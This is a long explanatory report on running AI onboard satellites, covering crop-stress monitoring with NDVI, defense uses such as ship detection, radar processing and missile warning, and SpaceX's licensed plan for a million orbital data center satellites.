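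Such mistakes do lasting damage because the model's developers need to see the images it got wrong. *Orbit-AWARE* (2026) argues that unreliable decisions in orbit can delay important observations and deprive developers of the evidence they need to keep the model working. One remedy is to send down a small random sample of the images that the model was confident about. If 100 of 1,000 confident judgments were wrong, a sample of 50 would contain five mistakes on average, with about a 0.5% chance of containing none.

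Another option is to split one model between the satellite and the ground. *StarMind* suggests that satellites could send features or tokens from a partly finished analysis to a larger model. This doesn't always reduce the data sent. The four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 turns a picture into 256 tokens of 2,560 numbers each, which takes 1.3 megabytes at two bytes a number. A JPEG of the same small picture would usually take less than half as much. Engineers would have to compress the tokens heavily to make them smaller than the JPEG.

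How much computing a satellite does in orbit should also depend on the circumstances. *In-Orbit Computing for Remote Sensing* (2026) proposes making this choice for each mission, based on its deadline, the link, the available energy and the model. A satellite with a ground station in view and a free radio should usually send the picture, since the larger model on the ground will give a better answer within seconds. Over the middle of the Pacific, with only a slow relay link, the same satellite should answer the question itself.

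### The work that stayed on the ground

Both demonstrations moved one step of a longer process into orbit:

| Task | Pelican-4 | YAM-9 |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | Ground | Ground, by Google |
| Testing before use | Ground | Ground, on 7,960 images and a flatsat |
| Deciding what to look for | Ground | Ground, by writing a prompt |
| Interpreting the new image | Orbit | Orbit |
| Finding map coordinates | Planned for orbit | Not part of the reported results |
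| Improving the model | Ground | Ground |
| Storing the archive and serving customers | Ground | Ground |

Training is by far the largest computing job on this list. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training data. Google trained the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on about 4 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly $10^{23}$ operations. A Jetson that sustained 10 trillion operations a second would need about 300 years, and it doesn't have enough memory for the job anyway. Planet's aircraft detector is probably far smaller, but people still have to label aircraft in thousands of downloaded pictures to train it.

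Planet is also expanding its work on the ground. It has opened a test version of an AI agent that lets customers search its archive with ordinary questions, such as where rainforest in Brazil has been cleared. With Nvidia, it is converting its daily images into embeddings, lists of numbers that let software find places that look alike. Both projects use many years of images of the whole Earth, more than any single satellite could hold.

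## Crop monitoring from orbit

Ward's claim that farmers need information and not necessarily pictures is true of raw images, which few farmers could interpret. But a useful crop warning also needs information that a new image doesn't supply, and much of that comes from the ground.

### How a satellite detects crop stress

Chlorophyll in a healthy leaf absorbs red light, while the leaf's inner structure reflects much of the near-infrared light, which is just beyond what people can see. A plant that loses chlorophyll reflects more red, and one that wilts or sheds leaves usually reflects less near-infrared. The normalized difference vegetation index (NDVI) combines the two signals:

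$$\text{NDVI} = \frac{\text{NIR} - \text{red}}{\text{NIR} + \text{red}}$$

Here NIR and red are the fractions of incoming near-infrared and red light that the field reflects. A healthy wheat field might reflect 45% of the near-infrared and 5% of the red, which gives an NDVI of 0.40/0.50, or 0.80. If it reflects 35% and 10% after a drought, its NDVI falls to 0.25/0.45, or 0.56.

Even a 10-watt computer can do this arithmetic easily. Explaining the result is harder, because other events can lower the same field's NDVI just as much. These reflectances are invented but plausible:

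| State of the field | Red | NIR | NDVI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Drought | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Leaf disease | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Healthy, but 40% harvested | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Healthy, under thin cloud | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

NDVI, an index of green vegetation, is calculated from the red and near-infrared bands. Cloud lowers NDVI but brightens both bands, so looking at them separately helps identify it. The farmer still can't tell from them whether to irrigate or spray. NDVI also falls when wheat ripens and turns yellow, as the farmer wants it to.

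More bands can narrow down the cause. EarthDaily Analytics, a Canadian company with eight satellites, records 22, according to Move the Needle's *EarthDaily aims to cut the work between satellite observations and useful decisions* (2026). Its shortwave infrared bands respond to moisture in plants and soil, and its thermal bands measure temperature, which tends to rise when a crop runs short of water. But these bands are much coarser than the visible and near-infrared ones, whose pixels are 5 m wide. A thermal pixel is 120 m wide and covers 1.4 hectares, more than many small farmers' entire fields.

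### What a warning needs besides the image

Crop warnings depend on comparing images over time, so the camera has to measure light consistently. EarthDaily's satellites point straight down and pass over at about the same time each morning, because a change in sunlight or viewing angle can look like a change in the crop. The company also checks its measurements every day against data from eight science missions.

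Haze also causes errors by scattering light into the camera, more of it red than near-infrared. If it adds 0.03 to the healthy field's red reflectance and 0.01 to its near-infrared, NDVI drops from 0.80 to 0.70, which is about 40% as large as the drop the drought caused.

Lavender (2022), in *Technical Note on Quality Assessment for GomX-4B HyperScout-1*, checked a small satellite camera for this kind of error. She calculated NDVI for farmland at Ceylanpinar, Turkey, from a HyperScout-1 image and from a Sentinel-2 image taken two days earlier. The HyperScout-1 values were reasonable for bare soil and sparse plants but too low for dense vegetation. The HyperScout-1 image had no atmospheric correction, but that probably explains only part of the gap, since its 70 m pixels can also mix crops with bare ground.

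Cloud masks also have to suit the camera, as SpIRIT's team found. Du, Del Prete and colleagues (2025) had the same problem with images from the Australian Kanyini mission, as they report in *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model*. Their detector classified about 40% of the image tiles correctly before retraining and 97% afterward.

Weather matters because the same field can need very different amounts of water from one day to the next. Agronomists estimate a crop's daily water need as

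$$W = K_c E_0$$

where $E_0$ is the water that a reference patch of grass would lose in that day's weather, and $K_c$ adjusts for the crop and its stage of growth. Software can estimate $K_c$ from NDVI, but it needs weather data for $E_0$. With $K_c$ at 1.1, a field needs 6.6 mm of water on a hot day when $E_0$ is 6 mm, and half as much on a mild day when $E_0$ is 3 mm. It looks the same from orbit on both days.

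The software also needs data on what is growing in each field and how far along it is. ESA's *Pheno-AI* project combines satellite observations with accumulated heat to forecast when the crop in each field will reach its main growth stages. Such a forecast could help distinguish ripening from stress. But someone first has to map the fields and crops. Kenya did not start a national program to do this until February 2026, according to Kenya Space Agency's *Launch of the CroME Initiative*.

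### How much of this fits on a satellite

The sizes below are rough estimates for a hypothetical region with 1 million km² of farmland, divided into 2 million fields of 50 hectares each.

| What the warning needs | Could a small onboard computer hold it? | Usual source |
|---|---|---|
| Camera calibration | Yes, with regular updates | Comparison with other satellites and test sites |
| Atmospheric correction | Yes, in simplified form | Ground software with weather data |
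| Field boundaries | Yes, about 320 MB | Maps and farm records |
| Crop type and planting date | Yes, a few megabytes each season | Farmers and surveys |
| Weekly NDVI of each field for five years | Yes, about 1 GB | Ground archive |
| Weekly images for five years, two bands at 10 m | No, about 10 TB | Ground archive |
| Daily weather | Yes, under 1 MB a day | Weather stations and forecasts |

Storage is therefore a smaller obstacle than it seems if the satellite keeps summaries of past images instead of the images themselves. Gathering the data on the ground and keeping every satellite's copy up to date is harder. If a farmer switches from wheat to soybeans and nobody updates the record, the satellite will compare the new crop with the wrong history.

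It would be simpler to have the satellite calculate NDVI and send it to a server that already has the other data. At two bytes per field, the results for all 2 million fields would take 4 MB.

However, a single number per field isn't always enough. If disease lowers NDVI from 0.80 to 0.56 in 5% of a field, the field's average falls only to about 0.79. The farmer would probably miss the outbreak and, even if warned, wouldn't know where to look. Farmers therefore often need a map of the field, which would show the outbreak and its location. With 10 m pixels at one byte each, the map takes only about 5 KB.

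### What satellites have analyzed in orbit

Several satellites have done parts of this work. HyperScout-1, which launched in February 2018, corrected its own images for viewing angle and sensor sensitivity and matched each pixel to a place on the ground. EOmag's *Hyperscout offers unique onboard data processing* reports that this took about a minute, while sending the raw data down from such a small satellite would have taken several weeks. The article mentions irrigation only as a possible use.

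The Indian company SkyServe came closer to monitoring crops when it ran its software on a D-Orbit satellite. The Hindu reports that, within seconds of the satellite photographing an area of Egypt and Sinai, the software had corrected the image, removed cloud and water, and identified vegetation. The data sent to Earth were a fifth of their original size.

JPL and the Irish company Ubotica developed vegetation software for CogniSAT-6, the satellite that also detected ships. Zilberstein, Candela and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating Onboard Inference for Earth Science Applications*, describe three methods for analyzing the spectrum of light from each pixel. One treats the pixel's spectrum $x$ and a known plant's spectrum $y$ as arrows and measures the angle between them:

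$$\theta = \arccos\frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

A small angle means a close match. Shade dims all the bands but barely changes the angle, so the method can recognize a plant in weak light. The program takes up 175 KB and needed 2.5 seconds in ground tests on the type of chip that CogniSAT-6 carries. Those tests checked that the chip gave the same answers as an ordinary processor, not whether it identified plants correctly. JPL later reported more than 90 runs of such spectral methods on the satellite, for vegetation, minerals, water and cloud.

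| Flight | Camera or data | Result relevant to farming | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperScout-1 | Hyperspectral, 70 m pixels | Corrected images with map positions | About 1 minute |
| SkyServe on D-Orbit | Images of Egypt and Sinai | Vegetation | Seconds |
| CogniSAT-6 | Hyperspectral, 5 m pixels | Vegetation | 2.5–4.3 seconds in ground tests |
| Intuition-1 | Hyperspectral, 192 bands | Vegetation density at Utah Lake | "Real-time" |
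| Kenyan student programs on a STAR.VISION satellite | Earth observation images | Crop health, yield, tea and coffee farms | None given |

KP Labs, which built the Polish satellite Intuition-1, reported the satellite's result itself in *Intuition-1* (2024). The Kenyan entry is the most directly related to farming. The Kenya Space Agency says 58 students designed, tested and deployed programs on the Chinese company's satellite, but it doesn't report the accuracy of any of the programs.

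No flight appears to have produced a crop warning with a published accuracy and delivery time. The times in the table cover only computing, not the wait for a ground station. Most of the programs also did something much easier than diagnosis, such as detecting vegetation that a farmer already knows is there.

The American startup SaraniaSat shows how far farming applications lag. Its founder started the company in 2016 to provide daily data for agriculture, but Eckles reports in *Blazing a Trail* that when it tested its software on the International Space Station in July 2025, the software found an airplane near Dubai.

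### Tests on stored images

The most ambitious farming application planned for orbit is soil analysis. ESA describes a plan for Intuition-1 to estimate potassium, phosphorus, magnesium and acidity, which farmers now measure by sending soil samples to a laboratory. But the soil models were built from aircraft images. *Red Teaming Models for Hyperspectral Image Analysis Using Explainable AI* (2024) reports that a plane photographed the fields in March 2021 and a laboratory tested 12 soil samples from each parcel. Researchers then adapted a version of the images to simulate Intuition-1's 192 color bands, but real satellite images are taken through the whole atmosphere and have coarser pixels. KP Labs' account of the satellite's first year includes no soil results.

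Du and colleagues ran their model on a computer aboard the International Space Station, but a camera fault forced them to upload stored images. Their tests on the ground included one task close to farming, estimating the mass of vegetation. They had shrunk the model from 1.2 GB to 73 MB, and its error on that task stayed within 3% of the original's. This is little evidence of how well the smaller model would assess crop stress.

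*In-Orbit Computing for Remote Sensing* simulated 12 satellites sharing one ground station and tested land-cover software on 4,940 stored images. The labels put all vegetation in one category, so even a perfect score would not show that the software could distinguish wheat from trees, let alone healthy wheat from sick wheat.

### How long a farmer can wait

Onboard processing can save only the time between taking the picture and delivering the result. For crops, most of the delay comes from waiting for a clear picture. Suppose satellites photograph a field every two days, as EarthDaily's eight do, and clouds hide it on half of those days. After stress begins, the average wait is one day for the next pass, plus two more days because of cloud. If sending and processing the image then takes six hours, the farmer gets the warning an average of 78 hours after the stress began.

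An onboard computer with a relay link might cut the six hours to a few minutes, reducing the total by less than 8%. Photographing the field every day would save 36 hours, six times as much. Daily pictures would also do more to address the concern of SaraniaSat's founder, who argues that speed matters because pests, disease and weather can change a crop's condition by the day.

No published study appears to have measured how much delay farmers will accept. These are rough estimates from the nature of each decision:

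| Decision | Acceptable delay after the image | Value of saving six hours |
|---|---|---|
| Planning fertilizer from soil data | Months | None |
| Forecasting a region's harvest | A week or more | Almost none |
| Adding fertilizer during the season | Several days | Very small |
| Adjusting irrigation | A day or two | Small, larger in a heat wave |
| Spraying against a fast-spreading disease | About a day | Moderate |
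| Moving animals or machinery from a fire or flood | Minutes to a few hours | Very large |

Digital Earth Africa's *When agronomy meets Earth observation* (2025) lists questions farmers ask, such as when to plant, when to fertilize and whether the last rains helped. Few of these questions need an answer within hours. ETH Zurich's *The satellite that whispers to the wheat* (2026) describes a system that forecasts crop development weeks or months ahead, so receiving an image a few hours sooner would make almost no difference to its forecasts.

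Many customers for crop data aren't farmers. Don Osborne, EarthDaily's chief executive, says his team lowered its forecast for Brazil's soybean harvest in December of the 2022 season, before the company had its own satellites and before the Brazilian and US governments' forecasts fell to similar levels. AgWeb's *Can Local Crop Stress Predict Global Ag Risk* reports that Greenwing AI, a startup whose first alert was about sugarcane in Panama, wants to warn of wider supply and market risks rather than tell farmers whether to spray or irrigate. A trader might pay to learn of such risks a few hours early, but a warning about one cloudy field isn't worth much to the market.

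### Fire, flood, frost and large hyperspectral files

The case for onboard processing is much stronger for fires. An Italian satellite program called IRIDE plans to map burnt land partly in orbit, with first results in minutes to hours. *Assessing the Added Value of Onboard Earth Observation Processing* (Thind, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) compares this with days for the European fire service EFFIS. Some of the gap comes from scheduling rather than onboard processing, because EFFIS works in periodic cycles while IRIDE would start when another system reports a fire. IRIDE's times are also targets, and the team was still adding the burnt-area model to the service. A map of burnt land would help a farmer find damaged fields and fences, but warning of an approaching fire would need a separate program to detect flames.

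Flood mapping also looks promising. The flood detector that Du and colleagues tested did slightly better on Kanyini's images than on those from the satellites that supplied its training images, even though their cloud detector failed on Kanyini's camera. Storm clouds can still hide floodwater from an ordinary camera.

Onboard processing helps less with frost. A farmer has to turn on heaters or sprinklers before or during the cold night, so the warning has to come from a weather forecast. NDVI requires sunlight and shows damage only afterward. A thermal image delivered quickly could show which fields are coldest, but a satellite in low orbit passes over in minutes, so it can't monitor them all night.

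Processing hyperspectral images in orbit is useful because the files are so large. Intuition-1's onboard computer was expected to cut the data sent to Earth from about 100 GB a day to 300 MB, according to Nanosats Database's *Intuition-1 Spacecraft*. At 50 megabits a second, that would cut the daily transmission time from over four hours to 48 seconds. A small satellite could then monitor far more farmland, even if no farmer needed a faster answer.

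For routine crop monitoring, a larger satellite with enough downlink can send its images to the ground, where the weather records, field maps and past images already are. EarthDaily collects about 100 TB a day and relies on automated processing to prepare the images for customers. *AI Powered Satellites Bring New Insights to Farming* (Martin, 2026) reports that Planet's Tanager satellites carry hyperspectral cameras and that the software company Metaspectral looks for crop stress in the data Planet supplies.

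## Threat detection and early warning for defense agencies

Few farmers lose much by getting a warning six hours late, but a navy looking for a ship could lose it altogether. If a ship moves at speed $v$ and the alert takes a time $T$ to arrive, the ship could be anywhere in an area of

$$A = \pi (vT)^2$$

A ship moving at 20 knots (37 km/h) could be anywhere within an area of about 270 km² 15 minutes after it was last seen, and within 3,600 km² after 55 minutes. Defense agencies have even less time to respond to missiles. A hypersonic missile, which flies at least five times as fast as sound, covers about 1,000 km in ten minutes.

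### Why defense agencies would pay for speed

Ward expects defense agencies to be early customers partly because of urgency, and partly because they watch oceans and hostile territory, where the nearest friendly ground station may be thousands of kilometers away. In a war, an enemy could bomb, jam or hack the stations. Brookings' *AI drives new opportunities and risks in space* lists attacks on the Japanese and Polish space agencies, and ransomware at 25 space-sector organizations in 2024. If satellites can pass an alert to one another, they can send it down to any station that still works, or bypass the stations. The US Defense Department's Space Development Agency (2026) reports a two-way laser link between space and an aircraft in August 2025.

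Defense agencies also have the money. According to GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), the Space Development Agency (SDA) expects to spend nearly $35 billion through fiscal year 2029 on a network that warns of missiles and carries military data. Its latest 72 missile-tracking satellites cost about $49 million each, while PhiSat-2 cost about €3 million. Most of the SDA's spending doesn't go to computers, but an agency with this budget can easily afford good ones.

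### From image to alert

After a satellite records an image, the wait for a ground station, the transfer, the processing and human review all delay the alert.

This example uses invented but plausible numbers. A radar satellite records 2 GB of data over a seaport 45 minutes before the satellite reaches a ground station. Its radio sends 100 megabits a second. Finding ships in the data takes ten minutes on the satellite's small computer or two minutes on a ground server. An analyst then needs five minutes to review the result. The satellite might also have a relay link, either a slow one at 100 kilobits a second or a fast one at 1 gigabit a second.

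| What the satellite sends | Wait | Transfer | Processing | Review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data to a ground station | 45 min | 3 min | 2 min | 5 min | 55 min |
| An alert to a ground station | 45 min | Under 1 s | 10 min, during the wait | 5 min | 50 min |
| Raw data by slow relay | None | 44 hours | 2 min | 5 min | Over 44 hours |
| An alert by slow relay | None | Under 1 s | 10 min | 5 min | 15 min |
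| Raw data by fast relay | None | 16 s | 2 min | 5 min | 7 min |
| An alert by fast relay | None | Under 1 s | 10 min | 5 min | 15 min |

Without a relay, onboard processing saves only five minutes out of 55. With a slow relay it saves far more, because the raw data would take almost two days to send. With a fast relay, it is quicker to send the raw data and process it on the server, unless the onboard computer can finish in a little over two minutes. Fast relay capacity is scarce, though, and many satellites may have to share it.

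A test by Ubotica, the company that worked with JPL on CogniSAT-6, resembles the slow relay case. SatNews (2026) reports that Ubotica's software found ships in a 2 GB image and reduced the image to a couple of hundred bytes giving each vessel's position, heading and size. An intersatellite link delivered this data in about 90 seconds, and the whole process took about ten minutes. Ubotica says the usual route through a ground station takes several hours.

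NOVI Space, an American satellite company, tested ship detection in orbit for the US Missile Defense Agency. NOVI Space's *NOVI Demonstrates Real-Time Marine Vessel Detection On-Board Its SEED Payload* (2025) reports that it took as little as eight seconds from taking the picture to notifying the ground. The targets were boats, not missiles, and the computer was on the International Space Station, which is in contact with the ground almost all the time through NASA's relay satellites, a link most satellites don't have.

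Putting the antenna near the fighting also avoids the wait. The radar satellite operator ICEYE sells direct transmission to mobile terminals, according to its American subsidiary, ICEYE US. Janes describes an ICEYE shipping container with four workstations that an army can place near the front line. A satellite 500 km up is above the horizon for places as far as 2,400 km away, so it can image a front line while in contact with a base well behind it. In the illustration, without the 45-minute wait, an analyst using the raw data would reach a decision in ten minutes, faster than either of the relayed alerts. ICEYE US's *ICEYE launches high-performance Gen4 satellite for commercial operations* promotes this kind of service, in which the request, imaging and delivery all happen in one pass. This approach won't work in the middle of an ocean or deep inside hostile territory.

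### Why radar gains more than photography

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) works at night and through cloud, which makes it valuable to defense agencies. It also produces data that nobody can use until a computer has done a lot of work. A camera's lens focuses light, so the picture is recognizable as soon as the sensor records it. A SAR satellite sends out radio pulses and records the echoes, and each point on the ground contributes to thousands of them. To calculate the brightness of one point $x$, software can add the echoes together:

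$$I(x) = \left|\sum_{n=1}^{N} s_n(x)\, e^{\,i4\pi R_n(x)/\lambda}\right|^2$$

Here $R_n(x)$ is the distance to point $x$ for pulse $n$, $s_n(x)$ is the part of that pulse's echo that arrived from that distance, and $\lambda$ is the radio wavelength. The exponential lines up the waves so that echoes from $x$ reinforce one another and those from other points mostly cancel.

The satellite's motion lets a small antenna do the work of a very long one. For a resolution of $\delta$ along its track, a satellite at distance $R$ has to collect echoes over a length of about

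$$L = \frac{\lambda R}{2\delta}$$

With a 3 cm wavelength, a distance of 700 km and a resolution of half a meter, $L$ is 21 km. The satellite covers that in about 2.8 seconds and, at 5,000 pulses a second, sends 14,000 pulses in that time. An image of 20,000 by 20,000 pixels would then take 5.6 trillion additions. Engineers use much faster methods that process many pixels together, but these still require a lot of computation for a small computer.

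Raw echoes also look like random noise, so ordinary image compression barely shrinks them. A camera satellite can save a lot of capacity by discarding cloudy images with a simple filter like PhiSat-1's. Radar passes through cloud, so a SAR satellite has no cloudy images to discard, and it has to form an image before a standard detector can find anything worth sending.

In 2020, Japan's space agency and the company Alouette Technology announced a synthetic aperture radar (SAR) processor that runs on reprogrammable chips (JAXA, 2020). Yamaguchi University and Fujitsu later developed a system that forms images within ten minutes, including the time to detect radiation errors and repeat the affected work. It runs on about 20 watts, so ten minutes of processing uses about 3.3 watt-hours, which a small satellite can supply. But ten minutes is a long time for an urgent alert, so defense customers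 would probably want a faster computer.

### Contracts for missile-warning satellites

SDA's missile-tracking satellites are the clearest case of a defense agency paying for onboard processing. Their infrared sensors detect a missile's heat. The onboard computer filters out the background, picks out possible missiles and forms two-dimensional tracks, which give each object's position in the image, motion and brightness. It then sends the tracks down as short standard messages. L3Harris' *Space Development Agency's Proliferated Warfighter Space Architecture Program* lists an $843 million contract from December 2025 for satellites with "advanced on-orbit data processing".

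Even this system relies on computers on the ground to locate a missile and follow it by combining tracks from different satellites. One satellite can measure only the direction of a heat source, so the missile could be anywhere along a line. A second satellite in a different place gives another line, and the missile is where the two lines cross.

Operators of Tranche 0, SDA's first group of satellites, told a satellite when to record, and it sent down ten minutes of raw data. GAO reports that the data took several days to arrive because there were only two ground stations and no working network of laser links to relay it. To keep to the schedule, the contractor had launched the satellites without their onboard processing software. SDA loaded it onto the first satellite in March 2025, when that satellite had been in orbit for nearly two years.

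Tranche 1, which began launching in September 2025, is a much bigger step. SDA wants its satellites to detect a launch without instructions on where to look, and to send tracks within moments through rings of seven satellites connected by laser links. As of January 2026, SDA and its contractors had yet to demonstrate the timely, accurate tracks they need against hypersonic missiles. The contracts are good evidence that the Pentagon wants onboard processing, but they don't yet show that it works well enough for this job.

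### The Shield AI and Sedaro test

In August 2026 Shield AI (2026), a maker of military drones and software, announced that its Hivemind program, which had previously flown aircraft, had run on a NOVI satellite. In orbit, Hivemind managed a group of six satellites, five of them simulated. It selected which images to take while keeping the batteries charged and the spacecraft pointed correctly. Software from the simulation company Sedaro checked Hivemind's commands before the satellite carried them out. The satellite executed 189 commands in 24 hours.

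This experiment tested satellite management, not threat detection, but the two could work together. If one satellite found a suspicious ship, such software could assign another to check it without waiting for an operator. In a second experiment, Sedaro's software raised the satellite's rate of starting contacts through the Iridium relay network by 8 percentage points. The companies didn't give the original rate, but the increase could help alerts get through. The US government paid for part of the research.

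### Synspective's letter of intent and Starshield

Synspective, a Japanese SAR company, wants to process its radar data on partners' satellites, according to Aviation Week's *Synspective Plans SAR Data Crunching On Orbital Compute Satellites*. In December 2026 it signed a letter of intent with Ubotica and the American rocket and satellite company Phantom Space to develop a demonstrator (Faleti, 2026, *Synspective, Ubotica and Phantom Space Plan Orbital AI Demonstration for SAR Intelligence*). Such a letter usually doesn't oblige anyone to build or buy anything. Ubotica and Phantom had already signed one in April 2025, according to TechCentral.ie's *Ubotica signs letter of intent with Phantom Cloud* (2025).

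Phantom's planned constellation, Phantom Cloud, would use Ubotica's processors. Payload reported that Phantom expected to start flying its own rocket in late 2026 or early 2027. A regular service would need a fast link to carry raw radar data from Synspective's satellites to Phantom's. SAR operators are only beginning to install such links. Capella Space, an American competitor, tested its first laser terminal in orbit this year (Jewett, 2026, *Capella Validates Mynaric Optical Terminal on Latest SAR Satellite*). For now, Synspective has an expanded agreement to use ground stations run by the Norwegian company KSAT.

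Much less is public about Starshield, SpaceX's satellite line for government agencies, and no public account establishes whether its satellites analyze their own sensor data. According to Saxena, Ward said in New Orleans, "If you're doing something like Starshield, you need early warning protection first," but this is an outsider's view. SpaceX has experience with this kind of mission, since GAO lists it among the builders of SDA's Tranche 0 tracking satellites, but those satellites belong to a different program.

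### False alarms and the analyst's queue

False alarms can cancel the time that onboard processing saves. An analyst who needs five minutes per alert can review 12 an hour. If the satellites send 20 an hour, most of them false, the queue grows by eight an hour. After three hours, a new alert waits behind 24 others, which take two hours to review. A navy in this position would be better off with fewer alerts, even if each arrived half an hour later.

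False alarms are especially dangerous in missile warning. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five missiles coming from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more missiles. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches.

The new US satellites also have to detect dimmer targets than older systems did, against a background that shifts quickly as the satellites move. Defense officials told the Government Accountability Office that detecting targets in heavy clutter was the most uncertain part of the program. The Space Development Agency replied that its Tranche 0 contractors had demonstrated clutter removal several times, for a range of targets. A second satellite can help because sunlight that glints off a cloud toward one satellite usually doesn't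 glint toward the other.

For ships and vehicles, the best safeguard is to send a small clip of the image with each alert. A clip of 250 by 250 m, at half a meter and one byte per pixel, is 250 kilobytes, which even the slow relay in the illustration could send in 20 seconds. An analyst could then dismiss an obvious mistake, such as a small island or an oil platform, at a glance. But radar images are harder to read than photographs, and an ICEYE representative told Janes that a shortage of SAR expertise had created a bottleneck for some users.

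### Decoys

Clips are less useful against deliberate deception, because a good decoy can fool the analyst as well as the software. Radar is surprisingly easy to fool. Three metal plates that meet at right angles send radio waves straight back to the satellite. With edges of length $a$, such a reflector has a maximum radar cross section, a measure of how strongly it reflects, of

$$\sigma = \frac{4\pi a^4}{3\lambda^2}$$

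A triangular corner reflector with 1 m edges has a radar cross-section of about 4,700 m² at a 3 cm wavelength, comparable to a ship's. A detector that relies mainly on brightness could mistake the reflector for a ship. A high-resolution image would reveal that it lacks a ship's shape, but an enemy could arrange several reflectors along a barge to imitate one.

Agencies usually guard against radar decoys by checking with a different sensor. A photograph would expose a barge full of metal corner reflectors, and an infrared image might show that it has no running engine. But waiting for another satellite takes time, and photographs need daylight and clear skies. An agency that acts on the first radar alert is more likely to be fooled.

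### Checking a model in orbit

Engineers on the ground can't easily tell why a model in orbit raised an alert, or whether radiation corrupted the calculation. Ubotica uses software to detect calculation errors caused by radiation, according to IO+'s *How AI satellites are transforming maritime security*, and Yamaguchi's system uses redundant processors for the same purpose. These methods can confirm that the computer ran the model correctly, but they can't show whether the model's output is accurate.

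Stewart Hall, of the satellite services company Telespazio, told a conference panel that European militaries won't accept decisions from opaque code. SatNews reports Hall's view that they legally need to be able to trace each decision to an accountable person. To help with this, operators could record the exact version of the model and its settings with every alert, and keep an identical copy of the model on the ground so that investigators could run the same image through it months later. KP Labs and ESA are also developing tools to explain what AI models in spacecraft do. An explanation could reveal, for example, that a ship detector was responding to wakes, though it would come too late for an urgent decision.

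How much a person should review depends on how long there is to decide. Guy de Carufel, who runs the satellite software company Cognitive Space, told the panel that nobody has time to call a meeting when a volley of missiles is coming. He also warned that automation carries a huge risk. SatNews describes broad agreement that machines have to handle the fastest defensive reactions and that people should authorize strikes. The panel did not settle how much to automate when there are minutes or hours to decide, as with most ship and vehicle alerts.

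### Keeping the evidence

Investigators can rerun a model only if the original data still exist, and some companies would rather not keep them. Viney Dhiri, who runs the space cloud business at D-Orbit UK, told another panel that operators should "extract the intelligence, delete it" and let somebody else store the data. But a government might later need the full image to persuade an ally or investigate a mistaken strike.

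A satellite can send an alert and clip at once and keep the raw data until it has a free downlink, so the operator gets a fast alert without losing the evidence behind it. At 2 GB per alert, 4 TB of storage would hold the raw data for 2,000 alerts. The Space Development Agency plans something similar for its Tranche 1 satellites, which will send tracks immediately and raw data when capacity allows. The agency's *Proliferated Warfighter Space Architecture (PWSA) Tracking Layer* (2024) describes laser terminals that carry both.

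## SpaceX's plan for a million data center satellites

A missile-tracking satellite works on data from its own sensors. SpaceX wants to launch satellites that run AI for people on the ground, in direct competition with ground data centers. In January 2026 it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' use of radio, for permission to operate up to a million of them. The FCC approved the plan, with conditions, on November 25, a week after the panel in New Orleans. SpaceX calls the constellation Starmind. (The research proposal *StarMind* is a separate project.)

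### The planned orbits and satellites

SpaceX applied to operate the satellites at altitudes from 500 to 2,000 km, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). Lasers would connect the satellites to one another and to Starlink, SpaceX's internet constellation. A request would go up to a Starlink satellite and cross to a Starmind satellite by laser, and the response would return the same way.

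SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), the company's March reply to objectors, includes a sample layout:

| Altitude | Tilt to the equator | Orbital planes | Satellites per plane | Satellites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 686–718 km | 29–31° | 750 | 333 | 249,750 |
| 707–744 km | 97–98° | 22 | 11,131 | 244,882 |
| 946–978 km | 29–31° | 750 | 333 | 249,750 |
| 967–1,002 km | 99° | 22 | 11,539 | 253,858 |
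| Total | | 1,544 | | 998,240 |

The orbits tilted by 97 to 99 degrees are sun-synchronous. Earth's equatorial bulge turns the plane of such an orbit by about one degree a day, which keeps it at the same angle to the Sun all year. If the orbit follows the line between day and night, the solar panels get almost constant sunlight. The other half of the satellites would stay within about 30 degrees of the equator and spend up to a third of each orbit in Earth's shadow.

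The sun-synchronous planes would be crowded. An orbit at an altitude of 725 km is about 44,600 km long, so 11,131 satellites in one plane would fly 4 km apart, each about half a second behind the one in front.

The satellites would measure 70 to 75 m, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026). That is about the length of a jumbo jet. An illustration in *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly* (Boucher, 2026) shows a model called AI1 with large solar arrays and a central radiator. SpaceX told the FCC that it would build different versions for different altitudes.

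### What the license allows

The FCC approved six altitude bands, none above 1,002 km. GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) reports that the agency accepted SpaceX's debris plan for the two bands below 600 km. SpaceX must file a final debris plan before it can use the other four, which start at 686 km. The March layout put every satellite in that higher range, so SpaceX cannot yet deploy most of the million unless it has since moved many of them lower.

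Thin air slows satellites down, especially at lower altitudes. A dead satellite below 600 km usually falls within several years, while one at 800 km can stay up for centuries. The FCC normally requires operators to bring satellites down within five years of the end of their mission. SpaceX asked for the option of moving some of its higher satellites into disposal orbits around Earth or into orbit around the Sun, but the FCC put off that decision.

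The license covers very little radio use because Starmind would rely on lasers, with radio only as a backup for checking on satellites and sending them commands. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* reports that SpaceX must stop any transmission that causes documented harmful interference and can't claim protection from other operators' signals. The license runs for 15 years from the day SpaceX certifies that its first satellite works.

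SpaceX had asked to be exempt from deployment deadlines. The FCC set four, which Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, lists. The last column gives the average pace if SpaceX does only what each deadline requires:

| Deadline | Satellites in operation | New satellites per day since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| November 25, 2033 | 1 | |
| November 25, 2035 | 100,000 | 137 |
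| November 25, 2038 | 500,000 | 365 |
| November 25, 2040 | 1,000,000 | 684 |

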